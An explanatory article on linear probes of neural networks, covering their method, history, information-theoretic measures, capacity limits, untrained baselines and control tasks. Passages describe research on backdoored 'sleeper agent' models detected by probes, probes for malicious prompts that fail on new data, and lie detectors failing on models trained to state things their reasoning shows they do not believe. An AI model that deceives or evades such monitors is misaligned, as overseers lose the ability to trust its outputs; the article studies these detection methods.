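# Linear probes of neural networks: their limits, and information-theoretic ways to measure what a representation carries

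## What is a linear probe, and what is it meant to show?

A linear probe is a simple statistical model trained on a neural network's internal activity to test whether that activity carries information about some property of the network's input. The property might be a word's part of speech, the truth of a statement or the colour of an object in a photograph. When the probe predicts the property well, researchers often conclude that the network represents it. Since about 2016, probing has been a standard method in interpretability research, the study of what neural networks learn and how they work. Researchers have disagreed for nearly as long about what a good score shows.

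### Layers, representations and frozen weights

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them according to a set of weights, usually applies a nonlinear function, and passes a new list to the next layer. Training sets the weights. In a transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, a tokenizer first splits the text into a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In an example from *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers), and successive layers update that vector with information from other tokens. The vector for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sport, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" appears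 earlier in the text.

The *representation* at a given layer is the vector that a network produces there for a token or a whole input. Nobody chose what the vector's numbers stand for, and a person could not tell by looking at them. Before probing, the experimenter freezes the network so that its weights no longer change. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. A probe has its own adjustable parameters, but fitting them must leave the network unchanged.

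### The procedure

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a language model represents parts of speech. "Book" is a noun in "she read the book" and a verb in "they book a flight", so spelling alone does not determine a word's part of speech. The experimenter takes a few thousand sentences that linguists have already tagged, runs them through the frozen model, and saves the vector that represents each word at one layer. Each vector is paired with its word's tag, such as noun, verb or determiner, and these pairs are the training data for the probe.

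The probe itself is one formula. For a representation h, the predicted probabilities of the tags are

softmax(Wh + b)

Here W is a matrix with one row per tag, and b is a list with one number per tag. Multiplying h by W gives each tag a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, and adding b shifts each score. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities that add up to one. With 1,000 numbers in h and 12 tags, W has 12,000 entries. Training adjusts only W and b, to make the correct tags as probable as possible. A probe with one or more nonlinear hidden layers between h and the scores is called an MLP probe (for "multilayer perceptron").

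Finally, experimenters test the probe on sentences that were not used to train it, which requires splitting the data carefully. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) probed models that answer questions about pictures. They kept all questions about a picture, and all its altered copies, on the same side of the split so that no test picture also appeared in the probe's training data. Experimenters usually repeat the process at every layer and plot accuracy against depth.

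Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls the original network f and the probe g, and points out that the probe's score depends on both functions and on the data used for each. Readers can easily overlook g and treat the score as a measure of f alone.

### Where probes came from

Neuroscientists first used this method on brains. In multivariate pattern analysis, or "decoding", they record a pattern of activity while a person looks at one of several stimuli, pick out a region, train a classifier (usually linear) to tell the stimuli apart, and test it on held-out recordings. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, describe an influential early result by Haxby and colleagues, who could distinguish responses to faces even after excluding the small area that earlier work had treated as the brain's face module. Keller and Eisenmann consider linear probing essentially the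 same method. Linear probing has much better data, though, because the activations of an artificial network are available exactly, while a typical element of a brain scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

The first such studies in language processing, in 2015, predicted grammatical and semantic properties from fixed word vectors. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) tested whether a classifier could recover a sentence's length, the words in it and their order from a vector for the whole sentence. They assumed that if no classifier can predict a property from the vector, the vector does not contain that property, or at least not in a useful form.

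In the same year, Alain and Bengio put linear probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and trained each probe to predict the category. The error was 99% on the raw pixels and fell almost continuously with depth to 31% near the output, although training directly pushed only the last layer to make the categories linearly separable.

*Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) used linear probes, which it called "diagnostic classifiers", for the more ambitious purpose of identifying a network's strategy for arithmetic. The network had 15 hidden units and learned to evaluate expressions such as "( ten minus ( five plus three ) )", reading one symbol at a time. It might have solved each bracket separately and stored the intermediate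 results, or it might have kept a running total. The two strategies require different numbers in memory at each step, so Hupkes and colleagues trained probes to predict both sequences. On long expressions, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running total and at 0.52 with the bracket-by-bracket results. The researchers concluded that the network roughly followed the running-total strategy, but noted that the fit was poor for expressions whose brackets are nested toward the right.

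### Why linear?

Hupkes and colleagues gave the reason most people still give for using a linear probe, which is that a probe should read out what is already in the representation. If the probe did complicated computation of its own, its success might come from that computation instead. Alain and Bengio pointed out that the last layer of a classification network is itself a linear classifier, so all the earlier layers have to produce something a linear function can use. Linear probes are also easier to train, because with the usual loss the problem is convex and training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

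*Neural Decoding and "Inner" Psychophysics* makes a parallel argument from brain research. If the brain tells patterns apart by linear combinations of signals, then a linear classifier copies an operation the brain performs. In *Probing artificial neural networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) accept this as a reasonable but limited stand-in for what later stages can use. Much of the computation in the branches of real neurons is nonlinear, as are most of the steps between layers of a language model, so a linear probe may miss information that the next layer could easily pick up. Restricting a probe to linear functions is a choice about what information to count, and researchers need to justify it each time.

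### What people use them for now

Researchers still use probes to study grammar. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) tested 25 open models of 14 million to 14 billion parameters with one of the simplest linear probes. It subtracts the average representation of ungrammatical sentences from the average for grammatical ones, then classifies new sentences by their position along the resulting direction. They fitted the probe on example sentences from the linguistics literature and tested it on 67 sets of English sentences, each built around a particular grammatical contrast. They counted the probe as successful on a set if it clearly beat probes fitted to shuffled labels. It succeeded on 13.4% of the sets for the smallest model and 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. Grammatical sentences also tend to be more probable, so the probe might have been detecting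 probability instead. But when Li and Kim fitted it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, no model lost more than about three percentage points of accuracy.

To study information leaks, Fedzechkina and colleagues at Apple gave three models a picture and a yes-or-no question about one object in it. Linear probes on the models' internal representations recovered, with close to maximum accuracy, the materials, colours and number of the other objects, which the question had not mentioned.

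Safety researchers want to use probes as alarms. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The experimenters computed a single direction from simple contrasting pairs, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model is doing something dangerous. That direction ranked triggered prompts above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time. Such results may not hold on different data. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious prompts on Google's Gemma-3-27b-it scored 100.0% on prompts like those in their training data but 16.5% on HarmBench, a different collection of harmful prompts.

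### Measuring in bits

Accuracy records only whether the most probable label was the right one. A finer account of what a probe has extracted needs a few quantities from information theory. Write Y for the label and R for the representation, of which a particular vector h is one value. Logarithms to base 2 give answers in bits. (Representations are continuous, so strictly the sums over h are integrals.)

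*Entropy* is the uncertainty about the label before anyone has looked at the representation:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair two-way label has an entropy of 1 bit, and twelve equally common tags have about 3.6 bits.

*Conditional entropy* is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the representation and draws every possible inference from it:

H(Y | R) = −Σ p(h, y) log₂ p(y | h)

*Mutual information* is the difference between these two, the amount by which the representation reduces uncertainty about the label:

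I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

A real probe does not know the true probabilities p(y | h). It has its own estimates, q(y | h). *Cross-entropy* is the average number of bits that those estimates need to encode the true labels:

CE = −Σ p(h, y) log₂ q(y | h)

In practice, the experimenter takes −log₂ of the probability that the probe assigns to each test example's correct label, then averages the results. Training minimizes the same average over the training examples.

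The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one distribution Q lies from another, P:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ [P(y) / Q(y)]

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. A probe's cross-entropy is the conditional entropy of the label given the representation, plus the average KL divergence between the true label probabilities and the probe's estimates. A high cross-entropy can therefore occur because the representation has little information about the label or because the probe uses the available information poorly, and we can't tell which from the cross-entropy alone.

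If a label is equally likely to be noun or verb, it has 1 bit of entropy. A probe that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a cross-entropy of −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, so it removes about 0.85 bits of uncertainty. A probe that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 has a cross-entropy of −log₂ 0.6, or about 0.74 bits, so it removes only about 0.26 bits. Both probes are 100% accurate, because they always give the correct label the higher probability.

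In this example, the representation determines the label. If either probe always ranks the correct label first, the label can be recovered from the representation without error, so the conditional entropy is zero and the mutual information is the full 1 bit. The remaining losses of 0.15 and 0.74 bits are all KL divergence, caused by the probes' underconfidence. Multiplying the weaker probe's W and b by about 5.4 turns it into the stronger one. Overconfidence can increase the loss more, since a probe that gives the true tag a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 6.6 bits on that one word.

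### Four meanings of "represents"

Belinkov complains that authors take good probing results as signs of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining any of these terms. Someone who says a network represents part of speech may be making any of four claims, and the evidence for them differs.

The weakest claim is that some function, however complicated, can decode part of speech from the representation. In the terms above, the mutual information is greater than zero. This claim is easy to satisfy because, by the data-processing inequality, processing a signal never adds information about its source, so anything decodable from a late layer was already decodable from the input. Ivanova and colleagues note that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", because the retina's activity contains the information needed to recognise objects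 even though the retina does not recognise them.

A stronger claim is that a *simple* function can read the property off. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference by comparing a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes contain at least as much information, but only the photograph would warn a person in time to react. Similarly, probe accuracy can rise with depth because later layers can make the property easier to read, even though the information about it can only stay level or fall. This stronger claim is the one a linear probe tests most directly, provided that the probe has not just memorised its training words.

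Probes are also used to claim that a representation adds something to the raw input. High accuracy alone does not support this claim. The word "the" is always a determiner, so a probe can tag it correctly from any vector that identifies the word, even if the network has done nothing with grammar. Adi and colleagues made sentence vectors by averaging word vectors, which discards word order, then gave a classifier each average together with the vectors of two words from the sentence. The classifier identified which word came first 70% of the time, against 50% by chance. Their likely explanation was that some words tend to precede others in English. No layer can add information for a reader with unlimited computing power, so the claim has to specify a baseline, such as the word alone, and a limited reader. Even then, an improvement need not come from learning. On handwritten digits, the error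 of Alain and Bengio's linear probes fell from 8% to 2% when they read the layers of an untrained network with random weights instead of the raw input.

The strongest claim is that the network *uses* part of speech to produce its output. A network can only use information that is present in the representation, but the information need not be in linear form, and it can be present without any later layer using it. To test for use, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the output changes. Evidence from neuroscience also suggests caution about inferring use from decoding accuracy. Ritchie and colleagues report that linear classifiers decode the direction of motion better from the primary visual cortex, where fewer than half of the neurons are sensitive to motion, than from area MT+, where most cells encode its direction.

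## Why can high probe accuracy say little about the network?

A representation in a language model of about eight billion parameters typically has 4,096 numbers, and a linear probe has a weight for each. Experimenters often have only a few thousand labelled examples. A probe with about as many weights as examples can fit labels that have nothing to do with the representation.

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

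If an experimenter labels n examples by tossing a coin for each one, there are 2ⁿ possible labellings. A linear probe can fit a labelling perfectly if some hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) separates the heads from the tails. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the labellings for which such a hyperplane exists, assuming that the points are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points in a plane lying on one line.

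Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Write C(n, d) for the number of labellings of n points that a probe with d adjustable weights can fit, counting the bias as a weight. Now add one more point. Each of the C(n, d) labellings extends in at least one way, because the new point lies on one side of the hyperplane or the other. It extends in both ways if a separating hyperplane can pass exactly through the new point, since a tiny shift then puts that point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one weight, so C(n, d − 1) of the labellings extend both ways. Therefore

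C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1)

A single point has two labellings, and repeating the step from there gives

C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)]

A line in the plane has three weights, including the bias. It can fit all 8 labellings of three points, and 14 of the 16 labellings of four. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings it can't fit put one pair of opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other class.

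With 4,096 dimensions and a bias, d is 4,097. The probe can then fit every labelling of 4,097 points and exactly half of all labellings of 8,194. The share it can fit drops sharply around 8,194 points, from almost all labellings at 7,400 to fewer than one in a quadrillion at 9,000. Cover described this as a capacity of two random patterns per adjustable weight. The same count holds for curved boundaries if the boundary's formula is linear in its weights. If an experimenter also gives the probe the square of each of the 4,096 numbers and the product of every pair, the probe has about 8.4 million weights and can fit any labelling of that many points.

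### Why held-out data is only a partial safeguard

A probe that fits random labels perfectly still can't predict the labels of new examples. Cover called a new point ambiguous if the hyperplanes that fit the training examples disagree about its class. For random labels that a hyperplane can fit, nearly every new point is ambiguous when there are fewer than two training examples per weight. With ten examples per weight, about one new point in nine is still ambiguous. If a separate coin toss decides each example's label, a probe may score 100% on its training examples but will score about 50% on new ones, so a held-out test reveals the memorisation.

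In text, though, words recur. Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin once for each word type, so that every occurrence of "table" gets the same arbitrary label. The test sentences are new, but most of their words appeared in training, so a probe that memorised the labels of those words will label them correctly. Control tasks assign labels this way to test a probe. If the representation is mostly a fixed vector for each word, whether the probe can memorise the labels depends on its capacity relative to the number of word types, which is far smaller than the number of tokens.

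Many words almost always have the same part-of-speech tag. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) gave every word a random vector and trained an MLP probe to tag newspaper text from those vectors alone. The probe reached about 90.2% accuracy on held-out sentences, while looking up each word's most frequent tag in the training data gives 89.9%. The vectors contained no information about grammar, so the probe must have learned, in effect, a table of words and their tags.

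A more general limit on memorisation comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*. They again assume n coin-toss labels, which contain n bits of information in total. If the probe's trained parameters can store at most P bits, its predictions can carry at most P bits about the labels, which leaves at least n − P bits of uncertainty. That much uncertainty forces a minimum rate of error (by a result called Fano's inequality), and after some simplification

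expected training accuracy ≤ 1/2 + √[(ln 2 / 2) × P / n]

Cover's count gives a value of P for a linear probe. On n points, a probe with d weights can produce only C(n, d) different sets of predictions, so its predictions can carry at most log₂ C(n, d) bits. For 4,097 weights and a million examples, this is about 38,400 bits, and the bound on training accuracy is about 62%. For the same probe and 20,000 examples, it is about 14,600 bits, and the bound is slightly above 100%, so it doesn't limit training accuracy.

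Zhang and colleagues conclude that if a probe reaches high training accuracy on a large dataset, the model must contain information about the labels. But real labels aren't random, so a probe may learn a simple rule from the wording of the input without using anything the model has learned. The bound is also too loose for their own probe, which combines a linear classifier with a small trainable adjustment to the model's word embeddings. This probe has more parameters than the 20,000 examples in their largest training sets, so the bound allows a perfect score even at one bit per parameter. Their comparison with an untrained network is better evidence.

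### Untrained networks

If probes do almost as well on a network with random weights, their accuracy can't be evidence of what training taught the network. Alain and Bengio found that random layers helped a linear probe classify handwritten digits, and Zhang and Bowman later found a similar effect in language. They used LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence one word at a time and were standard before transformers. They trained some on tasks such as translation or predicting the next word, and left others with their initial random weights. They then trained MLP probes to predict 45 part-of-speech tags, using all of about 50,000 tagged sentences or a fraction of them.

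| Tagged sentences used to train the probe | Each word's most frequent tag | Untrained LSTM | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.1% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |

When the probe was trained on all the data, the untrained network scored only about three points below the best trained one and above every network trained to reproduce its input. With 1% of the data, it did worse than the lookup table. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was recovering the neighbouring words from the untrained network's state and memorising the tags that went with each combination, which takes many examples. To check, they trained probes to identify the word a few positions away, and the untrained networks beat all the trained ones. Training had apparently discarded some of the detail about individual words while making their grammatical categories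 easier to read.

Probes scored 93.7% on the untrained network's first layer and 90.5% on its second, and most of the trained networks showed the same order. Some of the difference between layers therefore came from the architecture, although researchers often interpret such differences as showing where a network has learned to represent grammar.

In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) tested sentence encoders, which combine the vectors of a sentence's words into a single vector. They compared two well-known trained encoders, InferSent and SkipThought, with three random ones, training logistic regression, a linear probe, on the outputs of each. Over ten tasks, including sentiment and paraphrase detection, InferSent beat the best random encoder by an average of only 1.7 points. SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train, scored 0.4 points below the best random encoder,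 although its older word vectors put it at a disadvantage. All the encoders used trained word vectors, so these results concern only what the encoder adds to them.

Random encoders can do this because random weights rarely destroy information. If a 300-number word vector is multiplied by a random matrix with 4,096 rows, a linear function can almost certainly recover the original vector, so a linear probe can still read anything it could read before. Adding a nonlinear step can even help, since by Cover's count a classifier with more dimensions can separate more labellings. Recurrent networks also need the "echo state property", which means that the network's state depends only on the inputs it has received and that the influence of older inputs gradually fades. A random network with this property keeps a decaying record of recent words and their order.

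Random weights do not compute anything difficult from the words. In Wieting and Kiela's tests, a random projection identified which of 1,000 words a sentence contained 97.1% of the time, compared with 93.5% for InferSent and 79.9% for SkipThought. But it was at chance (49.8%) in detecting whether two adjacent words had been swapped. A random recurrent network scored 62.9% on that task, better than InferSent's 57.3% but worse than SkipThought's 69.4%.

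Zhang and colleagues ran a version of this test on a current transformer, Qwen2.5-7B. They compared probes on the pretrained model with probes on a randomly initialised copy, using logic puzzles, mathematics problems and factual questions. On most tasks, probes on the random copy scored within a few points of always guessing the most common answer. In true-or-false puzzles about who lives in which house, for example, they scored 51% to 54%, while probes on the pretrained model scored 60% to 81%. This is much stronger evidence than the memorisation bound that the pretrained model contributes something.

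Zhang and colleagues describe the random scores as close to guessing, but they pass over an exception. One task gives a chain of statements such as "All S are Q" and asks which of four relations holds between two terms, so guessing gives 25%. The random copy scored 57% and 55% on the two easier levels and 35% on the hardest. This is probably because the easier puzzles contain only the statements needed for the answer, so the kinds of statement present narrow it down. For instance, if every statement has the form "all X are Y", so does the conclusion. The hardest level adds irrelevant statements, which would weaken the clue. The pretrained model scored 100% on both easier levels, but the fair baseline for that score is the random copy's 55% or so, not 25%.

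### Correlated features and changed data

Even when a probe's accuracy clearly depends on the network's training, the probe may be detecting a different property from the one in its labels. Training pushes a probe to use any direction in the representation that helps predict the label. If the true statements in a dataset are exactly the probable ones, truth and probability predict the label equally well, so the probe could use either. Testing on held-out examples from the same dataset won't show which one it uses, because the two properties coincide there too. That requires data where they differ.

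Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained linear and MLP probes to predict language learners' proficiency from their essays. They used seven models and nine collections of essays in seven languages. They scored the probes on agreement with human ratings, penalising large errors more than small ones, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The average score across all the probes was 0.587 on held-out essays from the same collections and 0.379 on a collection left out of training. A baseline that used only the lengths of essays, sentences and words scored 0.446 and 0.336, so the probes' advantage over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

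Of the 806 Italian essays, 775 were at one of two neighbouring levels, so a probe that detects the language can already predict the level fairly well. Some of the fall may instead come from differences in how the collections were rated, because a probe can score higher on a pooled test by telling the collections apart, which isn't possible in a test on one collection.

Probes for truth have had the same problem. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two early methods for reading a model's beliefs from its internal state and reported that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways". The model was LLaMA 30B, according to a shorter account, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. They also argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models have beliefs.

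von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the particular properties that truth and lie probes confuse with truth. They had three models answer factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Linear probes from earlier work mostly separated the true answers from the false ones. But the instructions at the start of the conversation were enough to tell them apart, since every false answer followed a role-play instruction and every true one did not. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same role-play instruction and tested the probes again.

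They also tested whether probes detect instruction-following rather than truth. The model gets a sum, such as 7 + 6, and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. For Llama 3.3 70B, the table gives the probability that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Chance is 0.5, and a score near 0 means that the probe ranks the wrong answer higher in almost every pair.

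| What the probe was trained on | Each answer after its own instruction | Both after the role-play instruction | True answer breaks the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to identical prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

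The third probe could never use the instructions as a clue, and its performance was stable when they stopped being informative. It still failed the formatting test almost completely. The last row shows a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues, trained on data that included true answers that disobeyed an instruction. Its perfect score on the formatting test is therefore unsurprising, but its role-play result is more encouraging. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed this test and two similar ones almost perfectly, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed the role-play instruction.

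Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model gives as a helpful assistant. A probe that tracked the character's beliefs would fail their test, but it might satisfy someone who wanted to know those beliefs. Failing the formatting test is harder to excuse, because changing the brackets doesn't change the fact that 7 + 6 is 13.

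The accuracy of a lie detector also depends on how the model comes to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to say things that their written reasoning indicated they did not believe. Lie detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did sharply worse when the lying came from training.

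A probe can generalise to new data without its weights identifying a unique place in the network. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect false answers by Gemma 3 4B, each on one of three question-answering datasets, and each probe stayed above chance on the other two. The probes selected 22 of 348,160 neurons, but 19 of the 22 were strongly correlated with neurons that were not selected, and refitting on resampled data often produced a different selection. The selection therefore does not establish that the model represents its errors in those particular neurons.

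### Scores near the maximum

High accuracy also leaves little room for one representation to do better than another. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, the best trained LSTM led the untrained one by 3.3 points with probes trained on all the tagged sentences, and by 20.3 points with probes trained on 1% of them. The representations were the same in both cases, but with plenty of examples the probe could make up for one that was hard to read, so the scores bunched near the top. Researchers later used description length to measure such differences in how much data a probe needs.

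A ceiling on probe accuracy can also distort conclusions about training. Zhang and colleagues compared the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with six versions that had further training, some of it aimed at reasoning. They probed each model just after it had read a question and found that further training usually improved the probes by less than five points, even where the models' written answers improved a great deal. But on 4 of their 16 tasks the base model's probes already scored 100% and could not improve, while written answers improved by 11 to 14 points. On the hardest true-or-false version of the same puzzles, the base model scored 92.4% and the best later model gained 3.6 points, which removed nearly half of the remaining errors.

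The puzzles about houses are better evidence for the conclusion because the base model's probes scored between 37% and 81%, which left plenty of room to improve, yet no later model gained more than 5.3 points. On the mathematics problems, the base model scored 61% to 65%, and the best gains were 11 and 12 points.

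## How do control tasks and selectivity test a probe?

A probe that has memorised a label for each word can still do well on held-out sentences, because many of the same words recur there. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this memorisation directly. They trained each probe twice on the same representations, once with the real labels and once with arbitrary labels that it could only memorise.

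### Building a control task

In the control task for part-of-speech tagging, the experimenter draws one tag at random for each word type and gives it to every occurrence of that word. "Table" might become a past-tense verb and "the" a number. Because the tags are random, the network can't have learned them. To learn them, a probe has to identify each word from its vector and store a separate tag for it, since knowing the tag for "cat" doesn't help predict the tag for "dog".

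The control task uses the same 45 tags as the real one, and Hewitt and Liang assigned each word a tag at random, in proportion to the tags' frequency in real text. Otherwise the two accuracies would be hard to compare, since guessing is easier when there are fewer labels or when one label is very common. The frequencies match only approximately, because a word keeps its tag everywhere it appears, so the tag assigned to a common word like "the" occurs thousands of times. They say the exact distribution isn't crucial.

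A probe can only guess the random label of a word that never appeared in training. The ceiling on control accuracy is therefore the share of test tokens whose word types appeared in training, plus the share that are new words and guessed correctly. If 3% of the test tokens are new words, and the most common label is right for 13% of those, the ceiling is about 97.4%.

Predicting grammatical dependencies needs a different control task. Each word in a sentence has a "parent", the word it depends on, so in "she read the book" the parent of "book" is "read". The label is the parent's position, and a position drawn at random might not exist in a shorter sentence. Hewitt and Liang instead gave each word type one of three rules, with equal probability: its parent is always itself, always the first word of the sentence, or always the last. This matches the real task less closely than the tagging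 control does, because the real parent can be almost any word in the sentence, while the control allows only three. The probe also has to recognise from the vectors which word comes first or last, which is a different skill from memorising words.

*Selectivity* is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang recommended probes that have both high selectivity and high accuracy on the real task.

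### What Hewitt and Liang found

They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs. The sentences came from the Penn Treebank, newspaper text that linguists have annotated with tags and grammatical structure. There were 39,832 sentences available for training. The table gives the tagging results for ELMo's first layer, in percent.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
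|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same MLP, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

With default settings, the MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Because the MLP was so much better at memorising, its small lead on the real tags is weak evidence that it found grammar the linear probe had missed. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, because it had about 46,000 weights (the 1,024 numbers in an ELMo vector times 45 tags) and a modest number of common words makes up a large part of any text.

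Hewitt and Liang then tried to make probes more selective. For tagging, making the probes smaller worked best. Reducing an MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowered real accuracy by a tenth of a point and control accuracy by 12 points. "Rank 10" in the table means that the linear probe first compresses each vector to ten numbers, which leaves it with about 10,700 weights. Training on 10% or 1% of the sentences also helped with tagging, since the real tags took fewer examples to learn than the random ones, but for dependencies it lowered real accuracy too much. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, helped mainly with dependencies, and only at some strengths.

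Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time. It made the linear tagging probe more selective but the tagging MLPs slightly less so. Early stopping, which ends training after a fixed number of steps, made little difference to tagging but made the MLPs for dependencies more selective. Experimenters usually choose such methods because they narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. A narrow gap is a poor guide to selectivity, because a label memorised for a word in training is still correct when that word appears in a test sentence.

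For dependencies, the simplest probe was bilinear. It scores each candidate parent by multiplying the candidate's vector, a matrix of weights and the vector of the word in question. These are the results with default settings:

| Probe | Real parents | Random rules | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

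The paper's text gives 16.7 as the bilinear probe's selectivity, but its table lists that figure for the version with dropout. After Hewitt and Liang tuned the three probes for selectivity, they scored 7.9, 6.2 and 3.0. The two-layer MLP still had the highest accuracy on the real task, 92.8% against 91.0% for the bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang accepted that a bilinear function probably can't capture some information about sentence structure, and that an experimenter might reasonably prefer an MLP in such cases.

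Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes of ten linear probes and ten MLPs on part-of-speech tagging. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns, as in "rental equipment", where "rental" is an adjective. But they often tagged singular names ending in "s" as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLPs separately detected that the word was part of a name and that it looked plural, then combined these features into a distinction that ELMo may not make. They did not test this explanation.

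### How to read the number

The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, about the same work, explains the worry with an invented language with three parts of speech, Q, R and S. Suppose a network's representation separates Q from the other two but does not distinguish R from S. A probe that can also identify each word will memorise which words are R and which are S, and score well on a distinction that the network never learned. The post compares this to training a classifier on a camera's pictures, which doesn't mean that the camera has learned to classify images.

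Control tasks complement the comparison with an untrained network by showing how readily a type of probe memorises, which that comparison doesn't reveal. Hewitt and Liang suggest thinking of probes as craftspeople, whose results depend on their abilities as well as their materials. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers.

Selectivity does not divide a probe's accuracy into a part due to grammar and a part due to memory. Real tags are easier to memorise than random ones, because words with similar vectors tend to share a tag, so a probe can learn one rule for a whole group of words. A linear probe that memorises 71% of the random tags could therefore get much more than 71% of the real ones right from word identity. Barez and colleagues go too far in claiming that high selectivity indicates that a probe succeeds because the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".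 The blog post makes a weaker claim about one comparison between ELMo's layers, that selectivity "merely reopens the question" of which layer represents parts of speech better.

Low selectivity is just as easy to misread. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) used selectivity to track what language models learn during training. Selectivity was negative throughout training for two properties, the length of a word's dependency and the word's depth in the sentence's structure. These properties depend more on the rest of the sentence than on the word itself, so memorising an arbitrary value for each word was easier for a probe than predicting the true one. Selectivity still rose steadily, which suggests that the models were learning something about both properties.

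### Should a probe be penalised for memorising?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probing needs baselines but objected to using control tasks as one. In English, the tag of a word such as "love" depends on context, but in a control task each word has the same label in every context. The best probe for a control task is therefore a lookup table with no trained parameters, which returns the label each word had in training and guesses the most common label for new words. Pimentel and colleagues take this as a sign that control tasks are trivial and unlike natural language.

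With the figures used above, the lookup table would score about 97.4% on the control task. Zhang and Bowman found that looking up each word's most frequent tag gives about 90% on real tags. The table's selectivity would therefore be around −7, which correctly identifies it as a pure memoriser. The complaint about context is stronger, because Zhang and Bowman suspected that probes on untrained networks memorise combinations of neighbouring words, and a control with one label per word doesn't measure how well a probe can do that.

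Pimentel and colleagues also ask, "why should we punish memorization?" Knowing a language involves a great deal of memorising, such as learning words, so choosing probes for their selectivity favours probes that are bad at something language requires. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the experiment. An experimenter who wants to know what ELMo learned without being given any tags has a reason to limit how much the probe can memorise, because any tag the probe memorised for a word came from the probe's own training data. There is no reason to limit it when the goal is to find out how much can be learned about parts of speech from ELMo's vectors.

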